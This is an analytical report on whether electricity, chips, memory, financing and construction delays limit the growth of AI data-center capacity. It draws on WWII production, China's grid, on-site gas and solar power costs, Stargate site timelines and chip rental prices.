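The best precedent for overcoming shortages by political will is probably the American economy in the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, and it could decide which factories received scarce materials and what they were allowed to make.

Aluminium is a useful comparison for AI because aircraft factories needed huge amounts of it and smelting it takes a lot of electricity. According to official statistics, American production rose from about 148,000 tonnes in 1939 to 835,000 tonnes in 1943, or 54% a year. The government paid for many new smelters, and private companies ran them. At about 22 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a typical figure for the time, production in 1943 used

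835 million kg × 22 kWh ≈ 18 TWh

This was about 7% of the country's electricity, up from 2% in 1939. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers' share will rise from 4.7% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2030. So an American industry has increased its share of the power supply about this fast before.

The power system managed this mostly by running existing plants harder. Total generation rose by 55% between 1940 and 1944, or almost 12% a year, while generating capacity rose by only about 4% a year, from 51 GW in 1940 to 63 GW in 1945. The average plant's output rose from about 40% of its capacity to about 50%. The country also had large dams begun in the 1930s, such as Grand Coulee in Washington State, whose first large generator started in October 1941. New dams could go up quickly too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, built Douglas Dam in just over a year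 by working around the clock.

The Manhattan Project shows what the highest government priority could achieve for a single program. In September 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked the War Production Board for permission to use its top rating, AAA, which put an order ahead of almost all others. The chairman refused until Groves threatened to tell Roosevelt that the board was blocking the project. Workers then built a 238 MW power station at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in less than a year. Copper was too scarce for the magnets in one of the uranium plants, so the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to replace it.

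Oak Ridge drew roughly 300 MW at its peak in 1945, about twice the capacity of Grok 3's original cluster and less than a quarter of what Port Washington needs. A government can prioritize one project of that size much more easily than a whole industry. The War Production Board learned this in 1942, when so many orders had high priority ratings that the ratings lost much of their value. It then switched to allocating fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium to each program.

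These results also required powers and sacrifices that no government has proposed for AI. The board stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, banned most non-essential construction that April and closed the gold mines in October. The Army forced about 3,000 people to leave the Oak Ridge area, some with only a few weeks' notice. Military spending reached about 40% of national output. The public accepted this because the country was at war. In 2026, by contrast, voters were rejecting data centers, partly over their electricity bills.

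### What priority could add today

When a government gives some buyers priority for a scarce product, it changes who gets the product before it changes how much exists. If AI companies buy a share *s* of a fixed supply, giving them all of it would multiply what they receive by 1/*s*. The shares below are those given earlier for wafers, turbines, packaging and memory.

| Input | AI's share | Most that priority could add at once |
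|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, 2025 | 11% | 9 times as much |
| GE Vernova turbine contracts, mid-2026 | 20% | 5 times as much |
| CoWoS packaging, late 2025 | 84% | 1.2 times as much |
| High-bandwidth memory, late 2025 | 97% | 1.03 times as much |

These are extreme cases, since no government would take every new turbine away from households and hospitals. But they show that priority would help most with power equipment and least with memory, which was probably the tightest step in chip production in 2025. A government could order memory makers to convert production lines from ordinary memory to memory for AI chips, though this would mean fewer phones and computers. However, Washington has no direct authority over factories in South Korea or Taiwan, which make much of the memory and most of the advanced wafers.

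### China's electricity and its chips

China is a peacetime test of how much political priority speeds up building. According to official statistics, it added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, nearly nine times the 49 GW that American developers added. Most of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, so the difference in usable energy is smaller, though still very large. David Fishman, an analyst quoted in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), says China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's annual consumption. Germany uses about 500 TWh a year, more than twice what all American data centers used in 2024.

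Fishman says China has always had at least 80% more generating capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a margin of 15%. The Chinese figure probably overstates the power available at any given hour, because solar farms and wind turbines often produce little. Parts of China rationed electricity in 2021, when coal was expensive, and in 2022, when a drought emptied reservoirs. But Chinese officials treat data centers as a convenient way to use surplus electricity, and visitors to the country's AI companies found that nobody worried about power.

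China seems to have enough electricity for the largest AI sites but not enough advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 77,000. Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips because the United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese factories also can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so they make advanced chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips.

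This compares only two sites, and China may have larger ones, because Epoch AI's data covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Chinese companies may also spread their chips over more places or have less money to spend. But such a large gap would be hard to explain by a lack of electricity or political support. The Chinese government has treated chips as a national priority since at least 2014, when it set up an investment fund for the industry. The fund's three rounds have raised almost 700 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion.

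Government priority has worked much better for China's power supply than for its chips. Chinese companies already knew how to make the equipment for power stations, lines and solar panels, and officials could approve the sites. Advanced chips depend on machines that one Dutch company spent decades developing, and foreign governments have blocked their export to China. Money and political support can expand an industry much faster when its companies already know how to make the product.

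This is a reason for some optimism about power in the United States, since no foreign government is withholding turbines or transformers. But China built its power surplus by planning ahead of demand for decades, not in a rush to win at AI, and its officials can approve a power line without waiting for a county board or a public vote. If the United States copied China's methods now, most of the benefit would come after 2030.

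China has spare power, so its AI computing could also grow quickly if Washington allowed large chip exports. World computing would rise much less, because memory and packaging limit how many chips anyone can make. Most of the chips sent to China would otherwise have gone to data centers elsewhere.

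## Judge whether money can buy a way round the shortages

Builders can pay far more for electricity than most other customers because it is a small part of what AI computing costs. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs

8.76 million MWh × $60 ≈ $0.53 billion

and doubling the price would add as much again.

The equipment costs many times more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two sets of loans behind new computing capacity for the AI developer Anthropic. One provides $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The other provides $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing load, or $10.6 billion per GW. Chips and buildings together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per GW. The Information cites an estimate of up to $50 billion from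 Nvidia's Jensen Huang. If the chips last five years and the buildings 20, their yearly depreciation is

$34.5 billion / 5 + $10.6 billion / 20 ≈ $7.4 billion

With cooling and losses included, a site with 1 GW of computing load can draw 1.4 GW, so its electricity would cost up to $0.74 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price would raise the site's total annual cost from about $8.1 billion to $8.9 billion, or 9%.

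### The argument that power is a weak constraint

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is a weak constraint. The arithmetic above supports one premise of their argument, that builders can afford expensive power. Their argument also requires that somebody has extra power to sell at the higher price, and that this power arrives about as soon as the chips do.

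Most replies concern supply. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* argues that a data center can open in a year, while the energy infrastructure it needs could take a decade. If so, even a builder with unlimited money would have to wait for power.

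Works in Progress also calls electricity the main bottleneck but says the shortage is of grid connections, not energy. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. This partly supports Ho and colleagues' argument, because a data-center builder can avoid a connection queue by generating power on site.

On-site power was still fairly untested when they wrote. SemiAnalysis reported that month that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power. By September 2026, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers. They expected on-site power to supply about 3 GW of American computing load by the end of the year. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market and backed on-site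 gas early, but their count excludes announcements without firm orders.

### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, modeled a 100 MW American data center over twelve years. These are the losses they estimate from its total value of about $10 billion:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
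| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

A company should therefore pay double for electricity if that lets it open a year earlier. But if the loss rises in proportion to the price increase, the company breaks even at only about 2.25 times the normal price (1 + 550/441), and above that it should wait.

Holbrook and colleagues put a much higher value on speed. They say a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, so a power plant costing about $5 billion would pay for itself in 20 days. That can't be typical of the industry, because at that rate the 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025 would bring in $3 trillion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model implies about $24 billion per gigawatt for a new site, which is still large compared with the cost of the plant.

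### Four ways to power a data center

Newkirk and colleagues compared the cost of delay with the cost of power at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Their main case is the 131 MW site with 100,000 H100s. They considered a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. Each off-grid system had to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

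One solar power design distributes alternating current (AC) and the other distributes direct current (DC). Panels and batteries produce DC and chips use it, so the AC design needs inverters to convert the power to AC, then has to convert it back, losing some each time. The DC design avoids those losses, needs no inverters and is 18% cheaper on average. In West Texas its electricity costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 33 cents for the AC design.

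The authors then add the value of the computing that a slower option gives up:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power system + value of lost computing) / electricity delivered

They discount future costs and electricity by 7% a year. They value an H100 at its rental price of $2.40 an hour, so each year before opening costs

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

The site uses roughly 0.94 TWh a year, and 25 years of that use, discounted at 7%, comes to about 11 TWh. Spread over that total, the cost of one year of delay adds about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times Houston's grid price of 5.5 cents.

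The grid is usually cheapest without this addition, but with it the DC solar system is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. This result depends on the assumed construction times, which are two years for solar, about four for gas, and two and a half to five for the grid, depending on the state. If gas plants take three years instead, DC solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

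Solar costs vary greatly with the weather. A site in Colorado and one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site, because California's cloudy spells are much worse and the site needs enough batteries and panels to get through them. Changing the discount rate from 3% to 12% changes the cost of a given solar design by 27% to 43%. The cost difference between technologies is within one cent in only 3.5% of locations.

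### How far to trust the 85%

The value of lost computing matters most. Newkirk and colleagues charge the full rental price for every hour before the site opens, as if the company already owned idle chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and they treat most revenue as postponed, not lost. We can convert their $550 million for a 100 MW site into a price per H100-hour, using 1.31 kW per chip:

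$5,500 per kW × 1.31 kW / 8,760 hours ≈ $0.82

At the median location studied by Newkirk and colleagues, solar is a better choice than the grid only if an H100-hour is worth more than $1.61. If it is worth $0.82, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of all locations. The $0.82 value suits a company that can postpone its chip order, while the higher value suits one with chips already in storage.

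The study's waiting times for grid connections are also uncertain, because they come from the queue for power plants, not the one for data centers. On the other hand, the study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

The 85% is a share of mapped places, not of the sites developers want. Solar panels need about 4.17 acres per megawatt. If they produce a quarter of their rated power on average, a constant 1 GW load needs at least 4 GW of panels, or nearly 17,000 acres (26 square miles), before any allowance for cloudy weeks. Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems isn't on the market yet. The study also leaves out gas engines, which have become one of the most popular choices.

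### What builders use on site

| Source | Project | Size | Time to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | xAI, Southaven, Mississippi | 41 turbines, 1.2 GW | First units ran within about eight months of the site's purchase |
| Gas engines | OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | Over 500 engines, about 2.1 GW | Planned by 2025, about to start in September 2026 |
| Fuel cells | Oracle, Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | First gas expected 17 to 18 months after the first permit application |
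| Grid and gas plant | OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | First phase of 147 MW | 13 months |

The first three rows and their dates come from Holbrook and colleagues, and the 13 months from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

The engines in Shackelford County are like very large truck engines that run on gas, and each produces 4.25 MW. Together they can produce about 50% more than the site's computing load of 1.4 GW. The surplus covers cooling and lets operators repair some engines while the others run. An off-grid site has to buy this spare capacity itself, whereas a grid shares it among many customers.

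Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that air permits limit. Project Jupiter switched to them after trouble with its first design, which split the site into two gas plants. The developer requested a limit of 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for one plant, just below the 250 tons that trigger a full federal review. New Mexico's regulator considered limits that close to the threshold unenforceable. The developer lowered the requested limits, but withdrew its permit applications in April 2026 after more than 7,000 public comments.

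The fuel cells should emit about 37 tons a year, but the state's supreme court halted the permit process in August. The gas pipeline also missed its August date, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028. On-site power avoided the grid queue, but the project still had to wait for a permit and a pipeline.

xAI got power faster partly by using looser rules. Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, reports that its 35 turbines in Memphis at first ran without permits, and that the county later permitted 15. For its next data center, the company put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. That state let the turbines run as temporary units for up to a year without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court.

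Batteries absorb the rapid swings in power demand during training. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company installed 150 MW of batteries.

Short circuits are also harder to detect when a site runs on batteries and solar panels alone, with no engine or turbine. In a short circuit, an engine or turbine briefly delivers five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. The electronics attached to batteries and panels limit the current to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. An off-grid solar site therefore needs different protection, which helps explain why the system that ranks first across most of Newkirk and colleagues' map is rare in practice. Google builds solar and batteries on a very large scale but keeps those sites connected to the grid.

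### Laws on bringing your own power

Some states now require large sites to bring their own power. Delaware adopted such a law in August 2026 (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). These laws protect other customers from paying for new power stations, but they may slow developers who could have used spare grid capacity and must now wait for their own equipment.

Connecting to an existing power plant is often quicker, though it adds no supply. In May 2026, Texas approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. When the data center runs at full load, only 339 MW is left for everyone else. The state therefore requires the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes if ERCOT, the grid operator, asks. The data center must then shut down or switch to backup power.

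Money might also reduce local opposition. Arshad cites a Cornell University study of four American grids, which found that data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. The other $5.13 billion is less than 1% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing in 2026. Paying it would address complaints about electricity bills, but not those about noise, water or farmland.

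### Splitting a training run

A company can also divide a training run among sites that each have some spare power. Each site works on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model's internal numbers. Suppose a model has 5 trillion of these numbers and each takes 16 bits. A full set of changes is then 80 terabits, and sending it in 10 seconds requires

80 terabits / 10 seconds = 8 terabits per second

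One pair of modern optical fibers can carry more than that. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km through fiber, so distance adds little delay. The harder problems are securing the fiber routes and keeping the run going when one site fails.

Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites needs about 830 MW per site. Companies already build single sites that large, so splitting the run could make it possible without a 10 GW campus. But splitting it doesn't reduce the total power required, so the industry can't use this method to get round a national shortage.

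Anthropic already spreads its capacity in a similar way, though not necessarily for one training run. Its five data centers have a combined 1.43 GW, with 430 MW at the largest, and belong to several developers. Each developer brought a site with a power connection or permits already under way, so all five could be built at the same time.

Companies can also build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they compared. But war has made the Gulf riskier, and every country buys its chips from the same few suppliers.

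### When paying more adds supply

If factories can't make more equipment, paying a higher price, like getting government priority, only changes who gets it first. The wait for a new GE Vernova turbine is almost five years, so some buyers with early delivery slots now resell those slots. In one sale, the price was 16% above the original, or 46% above it with all costs included.

Gas engines are a better case for the optimists. Holbrook and colleagues report that the engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Utilities buy few of these engines, so most of the extra output can go to data centers.

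The 2.1 GW of engines at the OpenAI site in Shackelford County equals about seven months of INNIO's total output at its 2025 rate, but only two and a half months at the rate it plans for 2030.

Besides engines, however, on-site power plants need transformers, switchgear and electricians, which are scarce too. Developers also don't always have enough gas. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas had applied for a permit to run 5,230 MW of generators but had contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. Extra pipelines take time even where regulators are willing. One 13-mile line in Louisiana is scheduled to open 19 months after its federal application.

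Money spent on power can't produce more memory or packaging either, so if chips are the binding constraint, that spending only lets one company open a data center sooner than its rivals.

### The 110 GW estimate

According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden estimates that American data centers would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from off-grid sources to keep their share of grid capacity at 5% until 2030. Howden considers this unlikely.

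The percentage follows roughly from the growth rates given earlier, 19% a year for demand and 2% for the grid. After five years, the off-grid share is

1 − (1.02 / 1.19)⁵ ≈ 54%

The 3 GW of computing load that should have on-site power by the end of 2026 comes to about 4 GW when the sites' other power use is included. On-site power would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year from there to reach 110 GW by the end of 2030. The 75 GW of binding orders would not be enough, even if every project succeeded.

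But nothing fixes the data centers' share at 5%. Howden's figures imply total demand of about 190 GW in 2030. Their 5% of the country's 1,300 GW of generating capacity is 65 GW, and growth of 2% a year would add about 135 GW to the total by 2030. If data centers took half of that addition, they would get about 133 GW from the grid:

190 − 133 = 57 GW

On-site power would then have to almost double every year. This is possible, since Holbrook and colleagues expect it to at least double each year for several years, but their forecast depends on many projects that haven't yet secured permits, gas or workers. The estimate also probably overstates how much power the grid can supply to data centers, because some of the new capacity will be solar or wind and other customers will need more power too.

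### How long the money can last

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Worldwide spending is nearly $1 trillion. British railway investment reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847, so the American share is high but not unprecedented.

The share would have to rise quickly for growth to continue. The table starts from 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, increases it 1.6-fold a year, and uses the cost derived from EPRI's figures, $37 billion per GW of site power.

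| Year | Capacity added worldwide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 18 GW | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | 29 GW | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | 46 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | 74 GW | $2.7 trillion |

The 2029 figure equals about 8% of current US GDP, although other countries would pay part of it. Epoch AI argues that a sharp acceleration in computing would require dramatic economic changes because spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

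Lenders seem willing to finance AI computing in the short run. In its financing study, Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026, that revenue had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI developers' computing.

The loan terms show how much this depends on help from suppliers. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would also be repaid last. Google gives similar support to the data center loans.

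Suppliers can't extend such guarantees indefinitely. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. At $34.5 billion per GW, that would take about $690 billion, and guaranteeing the same share of it would make Broadcom's commitment roughly 20 times what it is now. The guarantees are also least reliable when lenders most need them, because if AI revenue fell short, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to cover its customers' debts.

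Some companies already find capital scarce. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Off-grid power makes raising capital harder for small developers. A grid application used to need a few million dollars, while an off-grid power plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion. Lenders want to see a customer first, customers want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer a credible date without paying for equipment.

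Money will probably become a serious limit for the largest developers only toward the end of the decade, unless revenue falters first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would raise the annual rate from $40 billion to $640 billion, almost as much as the largest American technology companies together are spending in 2026.

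## Check whether AI computing capacity has slowed

If shortages are limiting AI to the pace at which railways grew, growth in the computing capacity in operation should have slowed. Analysts can measure that growth only roughly, so people more often cite late projects, idle chips and rising chip rental prices, all of which can occur even if growth hasn't slowed.

A project can be late because its announced date was never realistic. In any fast-growing industry, suppliers have shipped many chips that owners have not yet installed. Rents rise whenever demand grows faster than supply, even if supply is growing quickly. Slower growth in running capacity would be stronger evidence of limited supply, but weak demand could also cause it. If growth slows while rents rise, limited supply is probably the cause, and if rents fall, weak demand probably is.

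### Late projects

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW of large data centers due to open worldwide that year, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, according to Utility Dive (2026), and developers had announced the other 11 GW but not started building it. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so Sightline expected that 30% to 50% of the capacity would not open in 2026.

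Even so, the forecast implied growth. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports that 16 GW was nearly triple what builders had completed in 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about 5.5 GW. If half of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 GW would still open, about 45% more than in 2025. If 30% were delayed, 11.2 GW would open, about twice the 2025 total.

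Delays were also common in 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Yet the industry added 2.7 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

Nobody has a full count of what opened in 2026, but Epoch AI's site data allow a rough estimate. In June, Epoch AI listed the estimated computing capacity of the large data centers it tracks, with dates. The sites in that list add up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 7.3 million at the end of May. At 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, the figure for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the increase comes to

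3.5 million × 1.2 kW ≈ 4.2 GW

Two of these sites, Abilene and Colossus 2 in Memphis, had added about 1.2 GW more by November. The tracked sites alone therefore opened more than 5 GW in 2026, more than Sightline found under construction for the whole year. Some of this capacity may have opened in late 2025 but not appeared in a satellite image until January. Sightline's forecast of 8 to 11 GW could still be right, but its count of capacity under construction seems too low.

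SemiAnalysis had already made that complaint. Sightline had reported that 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the US in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis checked those figures against its own image-recognition model and said they were wrong by a large multiple. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, but the Epoch AI estimate gives its criticism some support.

Sources disagree about 2027 in the same way. In April, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) relayed a count that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027, or 29%, was under construction. By November, SemiAnalysis found that about three-quarters of 33.8 GW in the top 20 American states was under construction. Seven more months of groundbreaking explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

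Whether a project counts as late can also depend on which date an analyst uses. The satellite-analysis firm SynMax estimated that about 40% of AI data center sites might miss their schedules, which the companies denied. One of its examples was the OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Tom's Hardware reported that all ten buildings were due in the second half of 2026, which would put the project far behind, since images from early April showed work on only one. But the developer had promised only the first building by late 2026, and Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be finished at the end of 2028, so the project was roughly on time by those dates.

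### How long the largest sites take

Build times are harder to inflate than announced schedules. Epoch AI measures them from when workers begin clearing land, which it dates using satellite images and permits. If it has no better evidence, it assumes a building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling and power equipment are still missing. This method could wrongly count a building as running when it has all its equipment but no electricity, like the ones in Santa Clara.

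Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from groundbreaking to 1 GW. The headline in Epoch AI (2025), "Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less", therefore describes the faster projects. The range was partly a forecast because none of the sites had yet reached 1 GW. Epoch AI expected five to do so in 2026.

At least three of them did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives each site's IT power as of November, meaning the power for its computing hardware alone. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and losses gives the whole site's power.

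| Site | IT power | Allowance | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1.2 | 1,244 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1.4 | 1,324 MW |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.4 | 1,154 MW |

Every other tracked site has less than 824 MW of IT power. Multiplying by an allowance of 1.2 would put the fourth-largest just short of 1 GW, so one or two of the five may have missed the forecast by a few months. The estimates aren't precise enough to settle this, because about 20% of them are off by more than a factor of 1.4.

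### The Stargate sites

Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, shows how delays at individual sites relate to a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the program's seven American sites in April. The last column adds what became known later.

| Site | Planned power | Completion expected in April | Later evidence |
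|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Third quarter of 2026 | About 1.15 GW in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | End of 2028 | Gas engines about to start in September |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 | Nothing running in July |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | End of 2028 | Full power perhaps in April 2029 |
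| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | End of 2028 | — |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | — |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives the July status of the Milam County site. Epoch AI still expected the New Mexico site to be completed in 2028 when it updated its ranking in November. SemiAnalysis puts completion of a delayed Oracle site by the same developer, apparently the New Mexico one, in 2029.

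Only Abilene was running in April. Epoch AI first estimated its capacity at 0.6 GW and halved that to 0.3 GW six days later. The site then roughly quadrupled in seven months and came close to its full size about when the review had expected. But at least one of the large sites due in 2028, and perhaps two, has slipped into 2029.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, mostly because the company rented from several cloud companies. Renting let OpenAI roughly triple its capacity each year while six of its seven best-known projects had yet to run any chips. Outside forecasters expected its capacity to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

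### Chips waiting to run

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips in storage because it lacked finished buildings with power. No one publishes a count of such chips, but we can compare how many chips the industry had bought with how many were probably running.

By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. Epoch AI doesn't know how long installation takes on average. If it takes three months, about 16 million were running, or 12 million if it takes six. So 20% to 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold may have been idle.

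That sounds like strong evidence of a power shortage, but we should expect roughly the same share without one. When total sales triple every year, as they did in 2025, a large part of all chips is always new. If installation takes *L* years, the share not yet running is

1 − 3^(−L)

This is 24% for a three-month delay and 42% for a six-month delay. Retailers with fast-growing sales likewise have more goods in transit.

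A constant delay also leaves the growth rate unchanged, because running capacity follows the same path as sales a few months later. Growth slows only if the delay lengthens. If installation had taken three months at the start of a year and six at the end, running capacity would have grown by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3, instead of 3. A power shortage on that scale would be easy to see in good data on running chips.

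The little evidence there is suggests that companies have been installing AI computing capacity faster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. CoreWeave is one company, though, and it may have had better access to power than others.

The site data provide another check on whether chips are piling up in storage. At a three-month delay, chips sold from October 2025 to February 2026 would have started running between January and May. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents, and at recent growth rates the five months would come to roughly 7 million. The tracked sites added 3.5 million, about half of that. The tracker covers about 44% of the world's AI computing, so its sites added about as many chips as expected if no stockpile was growing. Both numbers are rough, so this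 check could easily miss a stockpile of a million chips.

### Rents, quotas and the compute crunch

The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. This is unusual because chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely causes, since both were buying capacity faster than the industry was adding it.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than anyone can build data centers. The company lowered customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That deal moved chips from a company with fewer customers to one that couldn't serve all of its customers, without adding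 to the world's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how far demand might outgrow supply. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a request, while its memory speed mostly limits how fast the model writes the answer. The world's arithmetic capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory speed 4.1-fold. In the long run, whichever grows more slowly limits the total, so the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year.

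The study then calculates how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of total computing power, could write at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The answer depends heavily on the length of the request:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, depending on how intensively programmers use AI. It seemed to be growing tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, so demand relative to supply was growing by a factor of 10 / 3.4 ≈ 2.9 a year. For requests of medium length, demand would overtake supply in four or five months, in May 2026, if it started at the top of that range, and in about three years if it started at the bottom. A shortage was therefore likely if these trends continued, but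 its date was very uncertain.

None of this means that supply is slowing. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing this year and get all of them. If supply grows 3.4-fold and demand tenfold, next year they want 1,000 units and get 340. About two-thirds of the demand goes unmet, prices rise and companies introduce quotas. This may well feel like a slowdown to customers, even though they receive more than three times as much computing as before.

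The tenfold figure should also be interpreted carefully, because it is based partly on tokens that companies processed. Google and the industry each served about ten times as many tokens in a year, but they could do so with 3.4 times the capacity only because they also used smaller and more efficient models.

Supply has since exceeded the May estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks and need long requests, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only operations per second would have missed much of that improvement. Epoch AI calls this measure an imperfect proxy because it comes from specifications on paper.

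### How fast capacity has grown

The main growth figures measure different things, so a change in one of them need not mean a change in the others.

| What it counts | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2025 | 3-fold |
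| Record computing power at one site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months) |
| Record IT power at one site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold (doubling every 10 months) |

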